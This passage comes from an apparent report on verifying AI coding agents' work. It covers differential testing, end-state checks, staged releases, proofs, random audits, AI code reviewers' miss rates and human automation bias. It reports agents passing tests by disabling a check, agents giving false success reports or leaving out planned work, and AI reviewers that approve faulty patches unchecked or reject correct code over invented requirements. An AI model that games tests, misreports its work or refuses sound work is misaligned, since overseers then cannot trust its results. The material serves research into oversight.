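In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) gave an AI model an agent's patch and the developers' official fix, and asked it to write tests that would pass with one and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests whose results vary by chance.

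One patch was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library that in one mode reported an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent had switched off the check in that mode. This removed the false error and the official tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates in that mode. A generated test exposed the problem by supplying one.

Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an audit of 877 passing patches. Of these, 68 failed the developers' full test suite. Differential testing flagged 45 of those 68 and 215 others, so each method found patches that the other missed. Neither method flagged the remaining 594, but they may still be incorrect.

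How many correct patches differential testing rejects depends on how a team treats unclear cases. The researchers inspected 77 suspicious patches, judged only four to be correct, and could not decide about 51. If a team rejected every patch that behaved differently, between 5% and 71% of its rejections would be mistaken, depending on how many of the undecided patches were correct. Generating the tests takes little effort, so most of the work is judging the patches they flag.

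In everyday work, developers have no official fix to compare the agent's code with, as Wu, Feng and colleagues point out. They can compare it with the old version instead, which works well when most behaviour should stay the same. They can also compare it with a second program written separately from the same requirements, but this fails if both programs are based on the same misreading of the requirements.

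### Inspecting the end state

When an agent does work other than writing code, such as issuing refunds or updating customer records, the best evidence is the state of the database or service itself. Before the agent starts, a developer writes down what should change and what should not. After it finishes, the developer reads the result through a separate connection.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to refund €4.90 to each of 300 customers. The payment company's records should then show 300 refunds totaling €1,470. Both numbers would be the same if the agent had refunded one customer twice and missed another. A better check compares the list of refunds with the list of customers, which takes one more query.

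This method can correct false reports of failure as well as false reports of success. For example, an agent may stop working after the payment company accepts a refund but before recording it. The agent then reports a failure, and a second attempt could pay the customer again. Jarmak's solution is to give each refund an identifier that stays the same when the agent tries again, so the payment company can return the earlier result instead of paying again.

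A developer can query the service's records instead of relying on the agent's report. This usually takes only minutes if the developer has access and knows what the result should look like. The developer still has to trust the records and the query, and the query can miss damage elsewhere, such as an apology email that went to the wrong customers.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group first, often its own staff, then to more users in steps while watching for problems. This tests the actual software under real conditions, including combinations that nobody thought of. With a staged release, the CrowdStrike update would have crashed a few computers instead of millions.

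A small stage can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of affecting any of the first 500 orders. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 orders.

Someone also has to watch a measure that the error would change. The shop's coupon error would cause no crashes, and customers rarely complain about free delivery. Staff could notice it by comparing delivery income per order between customers on the old and new versions, but they would need to separate the error's effect from the intended loss of income on large orders.

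The method slows releases, requires a team to run two versions at once, and harms the customers who encounter a fault first. It suits changes that the team can reverse, because switching back to the old version does not restore deleted records or recall a sent email.

### Machine-checked proof

Tests and trial releases cover only some cases, but a proof can cover all of them. With a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. The checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or follow the argument.

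In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions for Lean. The result is about the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. As the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate its permanent eventually exceeds any polynomial in the number of rows, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰.

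Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement has the meaning people intended. Compare these two statements:

- For every polynomial, there is a grid size at which the permanent takes more operations than the polynomial allows.
- For every grid size, there is a polynomial that allows fewer operations than the permanent takes.

The first expresses the famous result. The second is trivial for any grid with at least two rows, because one can choose a polynomial that always equals zero. Lean would accept a valid proof of either, so someone who knows the subject has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as those of a permanent and an operation. They should also check the list of assumptions, which Lean can print, for any steps the author left unproved. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

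The gap between a formal statement and what people want is called the specification gap, and it affects software too. The shop's agent could give a valid proof that its function makes delivery free exactly when the basket is above €50, and the function would still handle coupons incorrectly. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, therefore includes an adversarial audit of its specifications. One example describes twenty attacks on a single specification.

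Proofs about software also assume that the formal model matches the program that runs, including the outside software it calls. Writing a precise specification takes effort, so proofs make the most sense for small pieces of code whose rules rarely change and whose failures would be serious.

### Random audits

A team that cannot check every change thoroughly can still estimate how many faults get through by choosing some changes at random after the agents finish them and examining each one as carefully as it can.

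If a share *f* of changes is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen changes are all correct is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a fault rate of 5%, the chance that 59 changes are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Auditors who check 59 randomly chosen changes and find no faults can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%, provided they never miss a fault. If they find one fault, that limit rises to 7.8%.

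Real auditors miss some faults. If they find only 60% of them, a 5% fault rate looks like 3%. They then need 99 clean audits to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, because at a 5% rate the chance of 99 clean audits is 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9%.

| Share of faults that auditors find | Clean audits needed to show a fault rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 60% | 99 |
| 39% | 153 |

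The last row uses the share of silent defects that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The number of audits hardly depends on how many changes there are, so a team with 100,000 changes needs about as many as one with 1,000. At an hour each, 59 audits take about a week and a half of one person's time. The calculation applies only if the changes are chosen at random, not if auditors pick the ones that look interesting or skip the long ones.

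A team can learn little about any single change from a low fault rate. If just under 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty, that is still almost 50 faulty changes, and the auditors will have checked only a few of them. A team that handles both page layouts and payments should audit the two separately, because the combined fault rate could be low even if the rate for payments is high.

### Three checks on the delivery change

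The shop's developer could have applied three of these methods to the free delivery change in less than an hour. The numbers here are invented.

The developer first reruns the original 212 tests on a clean machine. All of them run and pass, so the agent reported the result accurately. The rerun takes six minutes of computer time and provides no information about coupons.

Next, the developer asks the colleague who manages discounts to write down a few orders and their correct delivery charges, without looking at the code. One of them is a €55 basket with a €10 coupon, which should cost €4.90 to deliver, but the new code returns €0. The colleague thought of coupons because they work with discounts every day. Writing the list took them ten minutes.

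Finally, the developer runs last month's 2,000 orders through the old and new code and lists the 640 whose delivery charge changed. Sorting them by the price after any coupon shows that 31 came to €50 or less and should not have free delivery. At €4.90 per order, the mistake would cost €151.90 a month.

The developer sends the coupon order back to the agent, which corrects the function. The earlier results don't apply to the new version, so the developer repeats all three checks. The agent has now seen the coupon order, so the colleague adds a new order that comes to exactly €50 after the coupon and should still incur the €4.90 charge. The new version applies that charge, and the comparison now lists 609 changed charges, all for orders above €50.

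## Can an AI reviewer replace the human check?

The online shop's developer could also have asked a second AI system to review the delivery change. Its approval would be external evidence, but people can trust such a success signal too much. In experiments from 2026, AI reviewers found many bugs that people had missed, but they approved about half or more of a set of suspect patches that had passed ordinary tests.

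The reviewer has to judge whether the code does what it should, whereas FaithDetector checks only an agent's report. The reviewer may approve faulty code or reject correct code.

### Approving faulty code

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly using the stronger tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues had added to that benchmark.

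Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewers received the issue description and the code, and could run commands and write tests. They did not see the official fix or anything the first agent had written about its work.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
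|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

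Opus approved some patches with very little checking. At low effort, it approved 18 without any of the written reasoning it usually produces before a verdict, and six of those approvals were wrong. A developer who sees only "approved" can't tell these approvals from careful ones.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments named the defect. The reviewer may have passed the patch because it judged that the issue did not require the behaviour that the patch got wrong, and that judgement may often have been right. Another AI model compared the stronger tests with the issues and found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six. The acceptance rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often these reviewers approve something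 a user would call a fault, but six patches are too few for a better estimate.

Taken at face value, these rates mean that an AI reviewer only modestly reduces the share of approved patches that are wrong. By Shen and colleagues' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stronger ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at medium effort would reject 88 of the 167 wrong ones and 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before review to 9.1% of those approved. In the earlier example of when to skip a review, a human check was worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeded 3.3%, so under the same assumptions a person should still check what Opus approves.

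AI reviewers do better when the task is to list possible bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a bug, later confirmed by people. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were discovered afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments for 79.6% of the changes where a reviewer had caught it and 64.2% of those where it was discovered after merging, or 71.9% overall. The benchmark, CRBugBench, does not count false alarms, and an agent could name a bug and still approve the change.

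Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs not visible in the changed lines alone. On another 800 changes from two private codebases at one company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Most failures came after the agent had opened the faulty file. Across all runs, agents opened that file 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time.

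Agents can also rely too much on what the author wrote. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described its intended behavior, which differed from what the code did.

The quality of a reviewer's comments is a poor guide to what it misses. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but that the tool detected only 8.1% of known defects. The best systems in that study detected about a third, but they used older models than CRBugBench's best agent, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current tools. Still, developers see a tool's comments every day and rarely learn what it overlooked, so they could easily trust a tool like this more than they should.

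### Rejecting correct code

An AI reviewer that is too strict wastes people's time and can lead someone to break correct code by trying to fix it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether each solution met the requirement. The models could not run tests.

On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when asked for only a yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and propose a repair. Over the same steps, the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections cited a supposed logic error, often without an example that would show it, and another 14% cited a requirement that was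 not in the task.

The AI reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study rejected far fewer correct patches. They were newer models, they could run the code, and they were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences helped most. But the effect of the wording on GPT-4o means that a high catch rate alone isn't enough to recommend a reviewer, since a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting every patch.

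Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. Guo and colleagues, whose reviewers had become stricter when they received organized but unverified material, then gave six older or smaller models the results of the official tests. The models reviewed 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve software issues, 90 of them defective. These are the results for three of the six:

| Reviewer | Faulty caught, unverified material | Correct rejected, unverified material | Faulty caught, test results | Correct rejected, test results |
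|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |

Five of the six models, all except Qwen 2.5 (72B), improved on both measures. However, the reviewers saw results from the same official tests that determined which attempts counted as correct, so they only had to read the answer. The experiment shows that a weak model can use decisive evidence about a stronger agent's work, but not that it can judge that work unaided. Some models still misread the results. Llama, for example, sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend applying clear test results automatically.

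Execution-based checks help an AI reviewer only to the extent that the tests are reliable, and the official tests are available only in a benchmark. Guo and colleagues therefore tried a version that used automatic error checks and AI-written tests first and asked Llama only about the remaining cases. It caught 76% of the defective attempts but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones, and Llama was responsible for 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. Code that failed an AI-written test was defective 82% of the time, but code that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the attempts were acceptable, so a pass was hardly evidence that the code was acceptable.

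### When two reviewers miss the same faults

A team might add a second AI reviewer to catch faults the first one misses. As with two human inspectors, the gain depends on how much their errors overlap. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss exactly the same faults.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to have correlated errors because they share so much of their design and training. Shen and colleagues' results fit this. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the wrong patches, Haiku at high effort accepted 28, and 21 patches got past both. If their errors were independent, about 13 would have got past both, and with complete overlap, 26 would have. Some of the patches counted as wrong may be acceptable, which would also make the reviewers agree.

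Using models from different developers may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that a Claude model had written. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both reviews found 52.2% when the same Claude model did both, and 37% to 46% when different models did them. Together, two Claude reviews found 42.7% of all the planted errors, while one Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

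In CRBugBench, three merged reviews from different models found slightly fewer bugs than three from a single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) may explain why. It found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. According to Song, when two models on one leaderboard in that study both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the figure does not apply directly to code review.

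Two approvals look the same whether both reviewers are right or both have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the related point that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change. Those records therefore cannot show how common shared errors are in practice.

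Even reviewers trained by different companies can also lack the same information if they receive only a request that doesn't mention coupons. Giving one reviewer the written delivery policy would help more than adding a second reviewer without it.

### What people do with an AI review

If a person has the final say, the AI review also affects how that person looks at the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 professionals reviewed small programs with planted problems. They did some reviews without a prior review, some starting from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4, and some starting from a review that named every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatic.

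People who started from a ChatGPT review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for people who started without one. The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers had rated the planted problems as more serious, and both groups found a median of half of those.

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If people had found half of the rest, the same share they found when reviewing without ChatGPT's help, the total would have been about 71%. Instead, they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. They seem to have assumed that the other lines were fine, although the experiment did not measure what they were thinking.

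The AI review did not save time either. Reviews averaged 56 minutes with ChatGPT's help and 42 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even people given the complete list of planted problems took 57 minutes, probably because they checked each comment against the code.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Its estimates are consistent with anything from half to twice the odds of finding a planted problem. The model is also very old, and a better one would leave fewer serious problems for people to overlook.

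Later field studies are more favourable on time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average review time by 23.09%. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that Tata 1mg ran this experiment on its own tool in summer 2024 and excluded the largest quarter of changes from the analysis. The 23% figure measures only time, and a shorter review is an improvement only if it finds as many faults. At Meta, by contrast, reviews took longer when reviewers could see patches that an AI system had suggested in response to their comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) attributes the delay to reviewers feeling responsible for checking those patches too. Collapsing the patches in the reviewers' view removed the delay.

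One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would see no further comments from the bot and assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

### The case for automated review

An AI reviewer can read every change. The best agent in CRBugBench took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review, and a Haiku review at high effort cost less than a cent. For changes that get no human review, an AI reviewer that misses half the faults is still much better than no reviewer.

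AI reviewers can also be consistent. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it repeated its first verdict on every one. But rerunning a reviewer this consistent probably won't catch a fault it missed the first time.

The strongest argument for replacing the human check is that AI reviewers find faults that people miss. The 64.2% result in CRBugBench is for bugs that the projects' own reviewers had missed. Agents were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at finding code that would be hard to maintain. They are also improving quickly. The best result on the benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

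Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together find 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that human reviewers given an AI review would still find every bug they had found without one. Tufano's experiment suggests that they might not if they read the AI's comments first.

More comments also mean more work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not. AI review may still help, since the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

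Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can write and review code without human supervision only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. By that standard, the shop could let an AI reviewer approve a spelling correction on a help page, but a person should still decide whether to approve a change to delivery charges.

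## What helps people check better?

Letting people experience an automated aid's failures is the best-supported way to reduce the errors they miss. Telling them to be careful has mostly failed, and explanations can make them more likely to accept wrong output. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and online tasks. Few researchers have tested these measures on developers and counted the faults they caught.

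### Experiencing failures

In Bahner's simulation, people who had experienced missed alarms during training were much better at catching the first silent fault. Seeing a single wrong diagnosis seems to protect people similarly against commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in the same life-support system. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail (5%) and nine of the other 44 (20%) followed this wrong diagnosis.

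Only eleven people made the error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But in the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure also opened more of the readings they needed (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others) without taking significantly longer. Their trust in the aid returned to its starting level after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly.

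The students could tell that a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed on. Developers get no such sign from a silent defect. To get the same benefit, a software team would have to collect faults that passed the tests and show them to people.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs, since their participants learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. For a coding agent, the training could include a test with a wrong expected result, a false claim in the agent's report, and an AI review that missed a bug. The training in Bahner and colleagues' experiment took an hour and covered ten faults. In software, the closest evidence is that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, although practice could also explain the improvement.

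### Why warnings and explanations often fail

Skitka tested three sets of instructions on 144 students in the flight simulation, where the aid gave six wrong instructions.

| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

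Ordering students to check made no reliable difference on its own, but explaining the two kinds of error did, and it probably added only minutes to the training. The students who got the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. It had no effect. One likely reason is that the word appeared next to both right and wrong instructions, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check.

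Explanations don't always help people check AI advice, even though they provide something specific to examine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite earlier studies in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the advice and sometimes seemed to increase it. They suspect that people rarely think analytically about the advice. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Someone who doesn't work through an explanation can judge only whether it sounds competent, which it can even when it is wrong.

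Sources that people can look up may help them check an AI's recommendations more than an explanation of its reasoning does. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review agents' plans, cites earlier research which found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct, while showing sources could help people judge which ones to trust.

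### Accountability

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

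*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), however, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Professionals may already feel accountable, so imposing more accountability may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

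How well people check probably also depends on what they are accountable for. A developer whose manager counts merged changes is accountable for speed, and putting the developer's name on each approval will not change that.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. In one version, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third, they had to wait for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

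People liked these designs less, and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. A team that introduces such a design may therefore see the most improvement in reviewers who already needed the least help.

A milder approach is to give people only part of an explanation and leave them to complete the reasoning. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but the results again varied with need for cognition and with task difficulty.

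Nobody in these experiments reviewed code. In code review, an equivalent would be to hide the test results and any AI comments until the developer has written down a few cases the change might get wrong. This may help, because the reviewers in Tufano's experiment concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had already commented on. But a developer who finds the extra step annoying can type anything to get past it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, also notes that researchers have mostly tested such measures in single sessions, so they don't yet know whether the benefit lasts once the novelty wears off.

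### Planted faults

A team can deliberately put faults into some of the work that reviewers see. This makes faults less rare, gives reviewers feedback on what they miss, and lets the team measure the share they find.

Laboratory research supports this practice, which some airport checkpoints already use. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated baggage missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. Short periods of retraining, with many targets and immediate feedback, helped people maintain their performance during later stretches with few targets and no feedback. Rare targets had made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. The retraining made them more willing to report one, so it may also cause more false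 alarms.

In the earlier example, two of the 82 changes that pass their tests are faulty, or one in 41. If the team adds eight changes with planted faults that also pass, reviewers will find a fault in one in nine changes if they catch them all. At an hour per review, the added changes take eight hours to review.

The team can also use the results to estimate how many real faults it is missing. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so few faults the true rate could be from 36% to 81%. If they also find six real faults over the same period, there were probably about ten in total, and they missed about four. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones.

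Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command is a close parallel among users of coding agents. Few testers rejected the planted request, but the experiment did not show whether telling them about it would have made them more careful next time.

The other main objection to planting faults is distrust. In 2021, the maintainers of Linux stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after its researchers had submitted deliberately flawed patches to study the review process. Nobody had asked for the consent of the maintainers, who were giving their time to check the patches. A company could avoid the worst of this distrust by telling reviewers that it plants faults, revealing each one as soon as they decide, and not using the results to rank people. It also needs an automatic block to keep planted faults out of the product.

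### Approving a plan before work starts

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they edit anything, but people can rush this step too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

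The researchers then built WAYPOINT, which organizes an agent's plan for developers to review. It lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, what the agent could not inspect, the main decisions, and the checks that will determine whether each stage is finished. Developers can comment on any part of the plan or reject an assumption.

Sixteen people each used WAYPOINT to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

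| | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time and cost of the agent's work | 15.0 minutes, $3.29 | 21.7 minutes, $4.15 |

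WAYPOINT changed what people asked for, which warnings usually don't do. The researchers did not plant mistakes in the plans, so it is unknown whether WAYPOINT helped people find them. Agents followed requests better, but the review may have had little to do with this, because WAYPOINT also instructs the agent to check each commitment while it works.

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). They did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. They never saw the finished work, so its quality could not have caused their extra confidence.

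People can also treat an approved plan as a sign that the work succeeded. One interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had "already" seen it in the plan. In the experiment, one agent using ordinary plan mode made the server changes in its plan but left out the web and mobile changes. Its work still passed all the researchers' tests for that feature.

### Showing risks and gaps

Other interface ideas are still proposals. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 17 practitioners discussed the problems of reviewing large AI-written changes, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. The resulting design starts with an overview, then marks risky files and lines, then divides the change into the smallest pieces that can be applied without breaking the program or its tests. An AI "judge" marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.

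The researchers showed a video of a prototype to software professionals and analysed 43 survey responses, after discarding 54 that AI had apparently written. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that such a tool would help them assess whether AI-written code was trustworthy, and 63% expected reviews to take less effort. About a third had attended the earlier workshops. Nobody used the prototype to look for faults, so the survey doesn't show whether it helps people find them.

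Directing attention by risk makes sense if the risk estimate is good. In the participants' sketches, a file or line counted as riskier if people had rarely changed it. If staff adjusted the online shop's delivery function every month, it would look safe by that measure, even though a mistake there affects what customers pay. A green light on it could make the review worse.

Some survey respondents also wanted the tool to show live test coverage. That would reveal code that the tests never run, but it would not have flagged the shop's faulty function, which had 100% coverage. A list of the conditions in the tests would be more helpful, because a developer could see that every order in the tests had a coupon value of zero. None of these studies measured whether showing such gaps leads people to find more faults.

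### Why more checking is not always better

Teams may wrongly conclude that a measure improves checking because it raises numbers that are easy to count, such as comments, opened files or minutes of review. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could stay busy without evaluating anything. One described long sessions in which they mostly answered "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". But a short prompt doesn't always show a lack of thought, because the user may have specified the task well.

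People can open the right evidence and still not take it in. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, four of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed but could not recall them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Requiring these students to open more readings would not have helped, but asking them to write down the nitrogen flow and the value they expected might have.

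### A short review routine

These findings suggest five steps. The first three apply to a single change, and the last two are for the team.

1. Before looking at the test results, the agent's report or an AI review, write down two or three cases that the change could get wrong, with the correct result for each. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it is untested in code review.
2. Search the tests for those cases and run any that are missing. Most participants who failed to fix a silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had never checked a risk specific to the task. This evidence comes from software, but the study did not test whether telling people to make such checks helps.
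3. Write each actual result next to the expected one before approving. This is meant to counter looking without seeing, and it is also untested in software.
4. When a fault gets through, show it to the people who review that kind of work, along with the checks it passed. Simulator experiments support learning from failures, while the evidence from programming is only suggestive.
5. From time to time, plant faults that pass the tests, tell reviewers promptly which ones they missed, and record the share they found. The support comes from baggage-screening research, and the effect on code reviewers' alertness is untested.

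The first step, writing the test cases, depends on what the reviewer knows. For a change to a shop's prices, for example, the colleague who manages discounts should write them.
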